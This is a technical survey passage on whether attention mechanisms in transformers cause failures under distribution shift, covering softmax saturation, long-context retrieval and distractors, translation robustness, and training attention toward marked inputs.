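In *SSA*, Omar Naim, Swarnadeep Bhar, Jérôme Bolte and Nicholas Asher found a case in which attention probably does cause the error. They trained transformers to decide whether every number in a list is positive, using lists of 11 to 40 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

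The networks handled much longer lists if the numbers came from the same distribution as in training, but a single very large number could make the answer wrong. For the list 1, −2, 3, 70, the correct answer is no, but the network put almost all its attention weight on 70 and answered yes. It represents each number as a fixed vector multiplied by that number, so large numbers produce large attention scores and the softmax saturates.

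Naim and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The network classified single numbers as positive or negative without error, even when they came from a distribution 29 times as wide as in training. The information that −2 is negative was therefore available, but almost none of it reached the output. Networks without feedforward layers failed in the same way as full transformers.

Their remedy, called SSA, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

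f(x) = (1 + b|x|)ⁿ for x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 + b|x|)ⁿ for x < 0

Here x is an attention score, and the network learns b and n. As in softmax, each result is divided by the sum of all results. With b = 1 and n = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give the weights 0.643, 0.286 and 0.071. If all scores become ten times as large, the weights become 0.783, 0.215 and 0.002, whereas softmax would give the first input more than 0.9999. SSA saturates more slowly than softmax, but it can still saturate, since scores of 20, 1 and 1 give the first input a weight of 0.98.

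SSA kept errors on the list task low over a wider range of lengths and number sizes. It also improved predictions of linear functions whose coefficients were larger than in training, but it still performed poorly when both the inputs and the functions shifted strongly.

Naim and colleagues then trained two language models with 114 million parameters that differed only in this function. SSA lowered perplexity from 21.86 to 19.73 on text like the training data and from 24.58 to 22.07 on Wikipedia. Both models had about 12 percent higher perplexity on Wikipedia than on text like the training data, so the SSA model was better on both kinds of text but hardly more robust.

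Saturation may also depend on how a network represents numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the list task, handled large numbers but failed on lists longer than those in training. Language models split numbers into tokens, so a larger number does not necessarily get a vector with a larger norm.

### Flattening the weights does not repair regression

Naim, Bolte and Asher reached a different result in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. Each prompt lists points on a hidden polynomial g as x₁, g(x₁), x₂, g(x₂) and so on, then gives a new x, and the network must predict g(x). During training, inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. In the main test, the coefficients ranged from −σ to σ.

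For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 at σ = 1 and 27.06 at σ = 10. Larger answers make larger errors possible, so the researchers also divided the error by the average squared answer. This ratio rose from 0.00002 to 0.65; always answering zero would give a ratio of 1. Ordinary least squares, which fits the line directly to the listed points, was exact throughout.

The effective context size, 1 / Σⱼ aⱼ², where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, measures how narrowly attention is focused. It is 40 when the weight is spread equally over 40 tokens and 1 when all the weight is on one token. As the new x moved further outside the training range, the average effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8.

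If this narrowing caused the errors, flatter weights should reduce them. To test this, the researchers divided the attention scores by a temperature T, either in the trained network or throughout training. The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines and includes some of their other designs for comparison.

| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
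| T = 2, after training | 0.0002 | 4.20 | 29.99 |
| T = 20, after training | 0.15 | 7.33 | 37.32 |
| T = 1,000,000, after training | 0.27 | 8.93 | 40.75 |
| Temperature throughout training | 0.000007 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| No attention, plain averaging | 0.00007 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Flattening the attention weights did not restore accuracy, and strong flattening reduced it even without a shift. These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers measured the narrowing when the new x was outside the training range, but they ran the temperature tests with larger coefficients, where they did not report the effective context size. Training with a fixed temperature T also changes little in principle, because a network can cancel the division by T by making its query matrices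 T times as large.

The last two rows are more informative. A network without attention also failed, so narrow attention is not necessary for the failure. The successful design uses a transformer only to compute features of the inputs, then fits the listed answers with ridge regression, a variant of least squares. If all the listed answers double, its prediction doubles, whereas the ordinary transformer's predictions grew more slowly than the answers.

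Part of the reason is that most transformers rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing the output, which limits how large a prediction can be. Removing this step and retraining removed the limit, but the error at σ = 10 was still 35.98. Training on a wider range helped much more. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10 had an error of 0.49 at σ = 10, although its error at σ = 1 rose to 0.13.

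### Why the two explanations differ

Both papers find that a softmax temperature does not help. In *SSA*, neither a learned temperature nor any of five fixed ones consistently improved results. With any fixed temperature, a large enough input still makes the gap between scores wide enough to saturate the softmax.

The papers disagree about how much attention explains. *SSA* describes saturation as "a root cause" in one place and as one contributor in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Whether a list contains a negative number has a yes-or-no answer, however large the numbers are. Once enough weight falls on −2, the rest of the network only has to process inputs like those it saw in training. In regression with larger coefficients, the correct answer can lie outside the range seen in training, and better attention weights cannot enable the network to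 produce it.

Differences between the tasks do not fully explain the papers' different results, because both papers include straight lines with larger coefficients. On these, SSA reduced the error but did not match least squares, so the results are compatible. Naim, Bolte and Asher did not test SSA as an alternative in their regression experiments, so it is unclear how much it would help under the same conditions.

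### Attention that spreads out

Attention weights can also become too flat. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes a replacement for softmax that counters the dilution of attention in long inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) that changes over time can also flatten the weights. Their evidence comes from real data, so they had to define the relevant inputs themselves.

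A dynamic graph records interactions between pairs of nodes, such as people or countries, and when each one happened. Models use past interactions to predict whether two nodes will interact. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the earlier part of nine datasets and tested them on the latest 15 percent. Three transformers with different designs did worst on the datasets that had changed most.

Zhang and colleagues call a past neighbour critical if it is linked to several other neighbours or is part of a repeated interaction near the pair in question. On US Legis., a dataset with a large shift, hiding all critical neighbours reduced one model's average precision (how well it ranks real interactions above false ones) from 71.1 to 57.4. Hiding the same number of random neighbours reduced it only to 61.6. The critical neighbours were therefore useful, but the model did poorly even with them.

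Zhang and colleagues used differential attention to sharpen the weights. It computes two sets of softmax weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂, where λ is a learned number. With A₁ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), A₂ = (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) and λ = 0.5, the result is (0.35, 0.125, 0.025). The first input's share of the total rises from 50 to 70 percent.

Replacing only the attention step improved all three transformers, by 8.3, 5.7 and 2.9 points on average. The table compares the results of the team's own model, DiffDyG, with its attention measurements on five datasets. Entropy is 0 when one input has all the weight and rises as the weights spread out.

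| Dataset | Size of shift | Entropy, standard attention | Weight on critical neighbours, standard → differential | Average precision, standard → differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.271 | 3.29 | 76.9% → 80.1% | 99.0 → 99.6 |
| MOOC | 0.355 | 3.94 | 78.4% → 79.6% | 88.6 → 97.0 |
| UN Trade | 0.476 | 3.92 | 74.5% → 97.1% | 68.1 → 99.0 |
| US Legis. | 0.697 | 2.91 | 77.7% → 78.0% | 74.5 → 87.5 |
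| UN Vote | 0.752 | 3.23 | 82.6% → 98.0% | 57.2 → 88.8 |

UN Trade fits the explanation well, but US Legis. does not, because differential attention added 13 points there while hardly changing the weight on critical neighbours. Standard attention was also less spread out on US Legis. and UN Vote, the two datasets with the largest shifts, than on any of the other seven. Differences in history length could affect this comparison across datasets, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare entropy before and after the shift within a dataset.

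The 8-point gain on MOOC, where the shift was modest, suggests that differential attention also improves the model in general. The results show that changing the attention step improves predictions on these datasets, but not that a shift had flattened the attention weights.

### Learning a rule from noisy inputs

The most favourable synthetic evidence comes from *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks on strings of random bits, each labelled by a rule that depends on only a few of its bits. Before training, they flipped each input bit with probability p but kept the correct label. After training, the inputs change from noisy to clean.

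Under one rule, the label depended on whether most of five particular bits out of 40 were 1s, so the other 35 bits were distractors. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs with different settings, each on 2,000 examples. Even at modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy the noise allows. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 from noisy data more often than LSTMs did. Transformers can therefore find a few relevant inputs among many distractors, although the experiments measured which rules the networks learned, not where they attended.

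Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are unusually suitable because the true rule is also the one that predicts best from noisy inputs. This does not hold for most other rules. Suppose the label is 1 only if two particular bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with probability p = 0.32. If both noisy bits are 1, the probability that both original bits were 1 is 0.68² = 0.46. The best prediction from noisy data is therefore always 0, which is wrong for a quarter of clean inputs.

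Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random rules that depend on five to eight bits. Transformers reached almost the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed on clean data, except when the best rule for the noisy data was close to the true one. Transformers also failed to learn the majority function of four bits out of 30, and their advantage over LSTMs almost disappeared.

The preference for low sensitivity that Vasudeva and colleagues linked to robustness can worsen this problem. Peters and colleagues constructed a "trap", a rule for which a much less sensitive rule predicts the noisy labels almost as well. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule, while LSTMs memorised their training examples. Transformers could learn the true rule when the training objective was changed to reward sensitivity, but only if the reward had the right strength. When the true rule was the majority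 of four bits, the reward did not reliably help, because the wrong rule fitted the noisy data much better. Peters and colleagues note that many of these effects require more noise than natural data may contain.

### When attention is the cause

An abnormal attention pattern causes a failure if correcting only that pattern would restore the right answer. For the correction to work, the rest of the network must be able to process the information it receives from the corrected attention.

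The list with the number 70 comes closest to meeting this test, because the network could classify each number alone and a slower-growing scoring function reduced the errors. The evidence is still indirect, because Naim and colleagues trained a new network with that function instead of correcting the old network's weights. In regression with larger coefficients, narrow attention is at most a contributing cause, because the rest of the network cannot produce the right answers either. For parity, the shortcut's equal weights remain correct after the shift, and the fault is likely in the feedforward part. For the noisy bit strings, the training data favour the wrong rule.

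The benchmark of Spiegel and colleagues would allow a direct test because it lists the tokens needed at each step. An experimenter could force a model's attention onto those tokens on longer problems and measure how much accuracy recovers. Spiegel and colleagues compared the model's attention with the lists but did not force it to match them.

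## Translation and language models on unfamiliar, longer and cluttered text

In a synthetic task, the experimenter can change one property of the input without changing the rule. Real text rarely allows this, but it contains the shifts that users cause in practice, such as longer documents, unfamiliar subjects and prompts full of irrelevant material. The claim that attention helps with these shifts dates back to 2014, when it concerned sentence length.

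### Sentences longer than those in training

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network with attention and a network with a fixed-length vector, each once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The table shows BLEU scores on 3,003 news sentences, with the phrase-based system Moses for comparison.

| System | Longest training sentence | All test sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
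|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Fixed vector | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added 7.6 points when training sentences were limited to 30 words and 8.9 when the limit was 50. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 30 words outscored the fixed-vector network trained on up to 50. Attention helped most on long sentences, where the fixed-vector networks' scores fell steeply while the score of the attention network with the 50-word limit stayed level.

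One test sentence describes a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-vector network translated the first half correctly but then rendered the doctor's professional status as "son état de santé" (his state of health).

The two networks had the same training data and procedure, so this comparison is fairer than most later ones. Besides attention, they differed in their encoders, since the attention network's encoder read each sentence in both directions and the fixed-vector encoder read it only from left to right.

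The averages also reflect overall performance more than robustness. Lowering the limit on training sentence length from 50 to 30 words reduced the BLEU score by 22 percent for the fixed-vector network and 20 percent for the attention network. Some of that loss may come from having less training text, and averaging over all test sentences obscures the results on the longest ones, where attention helped most.

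Attention did not solve the problem of unfamiliar words. Each network had a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language and replaced all others with the same placeholder. Attending to the right source word does not help much if the network receives only a placeholder for it. On sentences without unknown words, the better attention network came within 1.5 points of Moses, but on all sentences it was 6.6 points behind.

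### Unfamiliar subjects

In 2017, Koehn and Knowles tested how well translation systems handle text on unfamiliar subjects. They trained an attention-based recurrent system and a phrase-based system on each of five collections of German-English text (laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles), and another pair on all five together. The table shows how well each system translated legal text.

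| Training text | Attention-based | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| Medical | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Software | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| All five | 30.5 | 32.8 |

When trained and tested on the same subject, the attention-based and phrase-based systems scored similarly, and each was ahead in some subjects. When the subjects differed, the phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 combinations. On legal text, the attention-based system trained on medical text reached only 13 percent of the score of the attention-based system trained on law. The equivalent figure for the phrase-based systems was 30 percent.

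The attention-based and phrase-based systems also made different kinds of errors. The German subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" means "Look around you". The attention-based system trained on software texts translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based system trained on medical text left words untranslated, giving "Schaue by dich around". From the output alone, a reader can see that the last translation failed but not that the fluent ones did.

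These results do not show that attention caused the failures, because Koehn and Knowles compared whole systems that differ in almost every part and did not include a neural system without attention. Given an unfamiliar source sentence, the decoder may produce word sequences that were common in training, even if the attention weights are on sensible source words. This explanation is untested because Koehn and Knowles measured word alignments in separate experiments.

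A shortage of training text is another possible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In English-Spanish experiments with about 0.4 million words of training text, the attention-based system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The attention-based system pulled ahead at about 15 million words, and the medical, software and Koran collections were all smaller than that. The subtitle collection had 114 million words, yet the attention-based system trained on it still lost in three of four unfamiliar subjects.

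### Very long sentences and rare words in 2017

With all 386 million words of English-Spanish text, the attention-based system had the better overall BLEU score, 31.1 against 28.4, but it did worse on sentences of 60 or more subword tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond 80 tokens, its translations were only 0.859 times the expected length. BLEU multiplies the score of translations that short by exp(1 − 1/0.859) = 0.85, so shortness alone lowered the score by about 15 percent.

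This finding is compatible with the 2014 results, because attention improved the translation of long sentences without removing the length limit. Bahdanau and colleagues found that attention was clearly better than a fixed-length vector on long sentences. Koehn and Knowles compared attention with a phrase-based system, which translates a long sentence piece by piece and has no comparable difficulty with length.

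Unfamiliar words, by contrast, had become less of a problem. Both systems now split rare words into pieces, and the attention-based system correctly translated 60.1 percent of the words that never occurred in its training data, compared with 53.2 percent for the phrase-based system. Many of these were names, which a system can copy piece by piece. Both generations used attention, so the main change from 2014 was how they split words. Some errors were still hard to notice, such as translating "einkesselte", a verb used here for police closing in on someone, as "stabbed".

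### Why modern systems are hard to compare

Today's language models translate legal text and subtitles far better than the systems of 2017, but this does not show that attention has become more robust. Broader training data can also raise scores. On the legal text above, the attention-based system scored 3.9 when trained only on medical text and 30.5 when the same architecture was trained on all five subjects, which included law.

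Pretraining does this on a much larger scale. If a model was trained on a large part of the public web, its training data probably included laws, package leaflets and film dialogue, so a test on those subjects may involve no distribution shift. Newer models also have more parameters and are trained differently, and nearly all use attention. An improvement from one generation to the next could come from any of these changes.

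*SSA* makes a controlled comparison between two language models that have the same data, size and training and differ only in the attention step. Changing the softmax function improved predictions on both familiar text and Wikipedia, but did little to reduce the drop in performance from one to the other. Other controlled comparisons concern text length.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2014 comparison on modern networks. It compares softmax attention with DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size state, much as the early encoder-decoder did. Each model received a passage of natural text and then had to predict the same passage again, token by token. Both had a pretraining window of 4,096 tokens.

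With a source passage of 2,048 tokens, the passage and its copy just filled the window. Softmax attention predicted 95.4 percent of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56 percent. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, the copy lay beyond the window. DeltaNet's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which it could achieve by guessing from the preceding words, and softmax attention's fell to 33 percent.

Additional training on copying brought both the softmax attention model and DeltaNet to almost 100 percent at 4,096 tokens. Softmax attention then dropped to 3 percent at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet declined gradually to 62 percent at 16,384. The softmax model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so unfamiliar positions can produce unfamiliar scores. This may explain the drop, but the comparison does not test it separately.

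*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without an added copying mechanism. The test hides a seven-digit number in neutral text of up to 64,000 tokens, 16 times the length used in pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over lengths and positions.

| Attention | Ordinary model | With copying mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole input | 49.7 | 54.8 |
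| Mixed design | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| Sliding window of 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The ordinary sliding-window model usually cannot reach the number. With the copying mechanism, it found the number almost every time, far more often than models that attend to the whole input. Architecture can therefore make a large difference beyond the training length, but this advantage did not come from ordinary full attention. The gains on realistic tasks were smaller, at 4.1 points on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks.

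For images, transformers can be compared with convolutional networks, which work without attention and are still competitive. In the experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues, a small vision transformer resisted almost every kind of image corruption better than a convolutional network with similar training accuracy. Earlier comparisons often gave the two kinds of network different sizes and training methods. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained both in the same way. The transformers' advantage against deliberately manipulated images disappeared, but they still did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, and the experiments attributed this largely to their attention-like design. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) then built convolutional networks at least as robust as transformers by dividing the image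 into patches, enlarging the filters and removing some activation and normalisation layers. So attention may help with unfamiliar images, but it is not necessary. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of transformer failures by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), still describes transformers as potentially very brittle under small changes to the input.

### The position of the relevant document

Language models can now process inputs far longer than any translated sentence, so researchers have tested how well the models use these long inputs. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions and gave them a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last. For GPT-3.5, accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

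Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave the models 20 documents with each question and put the one containing the answer in one of five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. The average covers English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish.

| Model | English | Average of four languages |
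|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models still did somewhat better when the document was at the beginning or the end, but the effect was far smaller than in GPT-3.5. Part of the remaining difference could be chance, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest of five scores, each based on 500 questions per language.

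The other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset, so most probably had nothing to do with the question. A search engine would return documents that resemble the right document, which makes it harder to pick out. Twenty documents is also a small input for models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering made its accuracy vary less across positions. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 18, and they found no clear reason for the other 22. Reasoning may help because the model can copy relevant passages into its own text and compare them, rather than relying on one set of attention weights to select the right information.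 *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2025) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed some basic cases until they had enough reasoning steps.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the beginning of the input and others the end. It cites evidence from Cuconasu and colleagues that this bias has only a marginal effect in systems that search for documents first, because misleading passages also land in the favoured positions.

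### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a simple retrieval task, to separate the effects of prompt length and content. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral filler, such as random numbers or a repeated sentence, or more sentences of the same form with other codes.

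With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept at least 96 percent accuracy up to 32,000 tokens, and three of the other four models did similarly well up to 4,000. With the competing sentences in the same places, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu's neutral-filler result seems to contradict the test in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, where an ordinary model with full attention found a number in neutral text only half the time. The results probably differ because Liu tested each model within the length it was built for, while *Copy-Paste Language Models* used inputs up to 16 times beyond the training length. A long input is a distribution shift only if the model has not trained on inputs of that length.

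The collapse among competing sentences may not be due to attention alone. Liu chose the subject of each sentence at random from 51 nouns, so some sentences gave a different code for the river, and nothing in the prompt marked which code was correct. With one rival sentence, a model that treated both equally would be right half the time, however well its attention worked. At 32,000 tokens, a prompt contained about 50 rival codes on average.

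Only sentences about other subjects are true distractors, because a careful reader can dismiss them. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was between 97 and 100 percent when the prompt happened to contain no rival code, and between 25 and 52 percent when it contained at least one. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, so the experiment did not test whether ordinary distractors alone reduce accuracy in longer prompts.

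For each model, Liu also chose the eight attention heads that attended most to the relevant sentence in a short prompt, and measured how much of their weight stayed on that sentence when the prompt grew. The average share fell from 0.51–0.77 in short prompts to 0.17–0.31 among competing sentences. The negative logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the models' loss, while the logarithm of the length explained at most 8 percent.

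Liu did not intervene on the attention weights, so this correlation does not establish that the shift in attention caused the errors. If several sentences match the question equally well, a head that selects correctly will divide its weight among them. The ambiguity of the question then lowers both the attention share and the probability of the intended code. In prompts without a rival code, the same measure explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation.

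Liu also examined a common way of testing the effect of length, in which the filler is hidden from attention but its positions are still counted. Du and colleagues had used this method and concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu found that hiding the filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did no harm when visible. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training. Visible filler can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5.

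Other tests also show that the content of the distractors matters more than their number. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept 50 distractors in the prompt and varied how many were easily confused with the target. The model answered correctly in all 15 trials with no confusable distractors, in 10 with one and in 5 with two.

The harm from distractors also depends on the task, as *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found for Qwen3-8B. On one set of problems, the model's accuracy stayed between 93 and 96 percent until the largest number of distractors lowered it to 83.5 percent. On another, harder set, the first few distractors lowered accuracy from 56.5 to 48.5 percent, and adding more lowered it to 36.5 percent.

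*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) suggests why some heads attend to irrelevant text. Induction heads need an earlier occurrence of the current word as a cue, and they kept at most 4 percent of their effect without it. The copying heads in this study kept 7 to 26 percent, so they repeat some earlier text even without that cue. This copying can be useful, since blocking eight copying heads from the added text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer when a prompt mixed helpful and irrelevant text.

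### The newest models on very long inputs

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world graphs (networks of connected items) in inputs of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at all three lengths. Gemini-3.8-Flash's score fell from 71 to 64 to 60 percent as the inputs got longer, but a drop of that size could be due to chance in this test.

The kind of filler also made little difference. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41 and 50 percent with every kind, and the open model Qwen3.5-35B between 38 and 46. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest with essays, at 88 percent, and lowest with code, at 72, but no two kinds of filler differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.6-Luna already answered most questions wrongly at the shortest length, so its stable score reflects the difficulty of the task as much as robustness. Essays,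 code and encyclopedia articles are also easy to tell apart from a graph, whereas Liu's rival sentences were harder to tell apart from the relevant text.

A common way to test whether a shorter input helps is to cut out the middle of a long prompt and measure the change in score. This can mislead because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, the middle often contains some of the information needed for the answer. The paper compared this method with removing only irrelevant text, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The two methods gave different results on every benchmark, and sometimes opposite ones.

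### Training, architecture and retrieval

Larger models and reasoning models tend to show smaller position effects, but the models in those comparisons also differ in their training data. Experiments that change one factor at a time give a better idea of why models have improved.

Training can reduce the effect of distractors without any change to the attention mechanism. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that was tested on factual questions with and without documents that did not contain the answer. These documents lowered its scores by 30 to 40 percent, even though training on synthetic long texts had improved its results on standard long-context benchmarks. After the model was trained on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents, the drop was 10 percent.

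Architecture matters most when inputs exceed the training length. The score margin needed to keep a given attention weight grows with the logarithm of the input length, so one remedy is to multiply the queries by a factor that grows in the same way. Suppose a relevant token scores 12 points above 8,000 others, which gives it a weight of 0.95. With 64,000 others, the same margin gives a weight of 0.72. Multiplying the queries by ln 64,000 / ln 8,000 = 1.23 raises the margin to 14.8 and the weight to 0.98.

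*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tested this kind of scaling on a model with full attention. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Input length | One hidden item, unscaled → scaled | Several keys, unscaled → scaled | Tracking variables, unscaled → scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 99 → 100 | 92 → 98 | 17 → 19 |
| 32,000 tokens | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
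| 64,000 tokens | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |

Dilution was evidently a main cause of the retrieval failure, because correcting the scale restored most of the accuracy. Tracking the values of variables requires several linked steps, and on that task the scaling only brought the model back to its poor score at 16,000 tokens.

Changing how a model represents positions can also help. The method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) raised average accuracy across five tasks by 2.4 to 8.9 points in four models. The largest gains, 9.0 to 17.6 points, came on NoLiMa, a retrieval test in which the question and the relevant passage share few words. LLMLingua-2, which shortens the prompt instead, did worse than the unchanged model on every task.

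Retrieval avoids the problem by giving the model less to read. In *You don't need long context* (2026), agents that opened only the relevant parts of each document were as accurate on LongBench v2 as models that received the full documents. The paper found no task that inherently requires a long context. *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) reports more mixed results for a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a long text in chunks. It compares a version that chooses which chunks to read with one that reads them all. On a question-answering test, the selective version's score fell from 82.8 percent at 28,000 tokens to 75.0 percent at 896,000, while the other's fell from 82.0 to 68.8 percent. On LongBench v2, the two were almost equal overall, but reading everything worked better for questions about a single document.

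Selecting passages before the model reads them can also lower its score. The same model averaged 57.7 percent on the question-answering test when it read chunks chosen by a standard vector-similarity search, compared with 75.0 percent when it read everything.

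## Training attention to favour marked inputs

Comparing whole systems does not show whether good selection causes robustness. Researchers test this more directly by marking the inputs that matter, training the network to give them large attention weights, and measuring its performance under distribution shift. If good selection causes robustness, the network's performance should drop less than that of an identical network trained without the marks.

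A test under distribution shift is informative only if selecting the wrong inputs hurts performance after the shift, as when a spurious correlation breaks. The test also needs a control, because any extra penalty makes a network fit its training data less closely, and that alone can improve results on new data. The best control is an equally strong penalty with random marks. Few studies meet both conditions, and most of the recent controlled ones use images.

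### A penalty on the weights

The usual method adds a term to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σᵢ (αᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on input i, dᵢ is its target weight, and λ sets how much the agreement counts. The marks are needed only during training.

For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator explains that a dog cannot be sleeping while it swims. This marks "swims", "sleeping" and both occurrences of "dog", so each of the four gets a target attention weight of 0.25 and every other token gets 0. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between the weights and their targets. If a head puts 0.1 on each marked word and 0.6 on the full stop, the penalty is 4 × 0.15² + 0.6² = 0.45. If training moves the weights to 0.2 on each marked word and 0.2 on the full stop, the penalty falls to 0.05.

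A simpler penalty would count only the weight outside the marked words, but a head could then reduce it to zero by putting all its weight on one "dog" and ignoring both verbs. The squared penalty would be 0.75 in that case. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports such a collapse in a model trained to attend to the signer's hands and face. Penalising weight on the background lowered BLEURT, an automatic score of translation quality, from 36.8 to 36.5, while matching a full target distribution raised it to 42.2.

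The strength of the penalty also affects performance. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter language model learned to imitate a teacher's attention. Its average score was 34.0 when the attention loss counted half as much as the main loss, 32.9 when they counted equally, and 31.8 when the attention loss counted double.

### Word alignments as targets in translation

Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, trained the attention of a recurrent translation network to match alignments generated automatically by the conventional aligner GIZA++. They were concerned about rare words. Attention scores depend on the words already produced, so a placeholder for an unknown word gives the decoder little information, and one wrong word can lead to another.

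English product titles are full of brand names and specifications. When they were translated into French, supervision raised BLEU from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9, depending on the form and strength of the penalty. On talks translated from German, BLEU rose only from 23.4 to 23.8, and the translation edit rate, which measures how much an editor would have to change, got slightly worse, from 60.1 to 60.8. Chen and colleagues assume that the alignments in talks are easier for the network to learn by itself.

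Part of the gain on titles may come from more accurate placeholder replacement rather than better predictions. Like the system of Luong and colleagues, this one used its attention weights to replace placeholders, so a better-placed weight could put the right brand name directly into the translation.

One of their comparisons does involve a distribution shift. A network trained on general text, such as parliamentary debates and news, had an edit rate of 77.4 on the titles, compared with 68.5 for one trained on product text. Supervising the first network lowered its rate to 74.5, which closed about a third of the gap. The test had 910 titles and included no control with shuffled alignments.

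Later work on supervised alignment mostly aimed to improve the alignments themselves. The 2022 tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* describes how Zenkel and colleagues cut their aligner's alignment error rate from 0.179 to 0.163 by training it further on its own first set of alignments. This error rate does not measure how well a network translates after a distribution shift.

### Human explanations as targets in language inference

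The strongest evidence on text comes from *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021). Training a model to attend to the words in people's explanations should make it rely less on the shortcut of classifying a sentence pair from its hypothesis alone. Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs with explanations. They supervised the attention weights from the [CLS] token, whose vector BERT uses to classify the pair, in three heads of the last layer.

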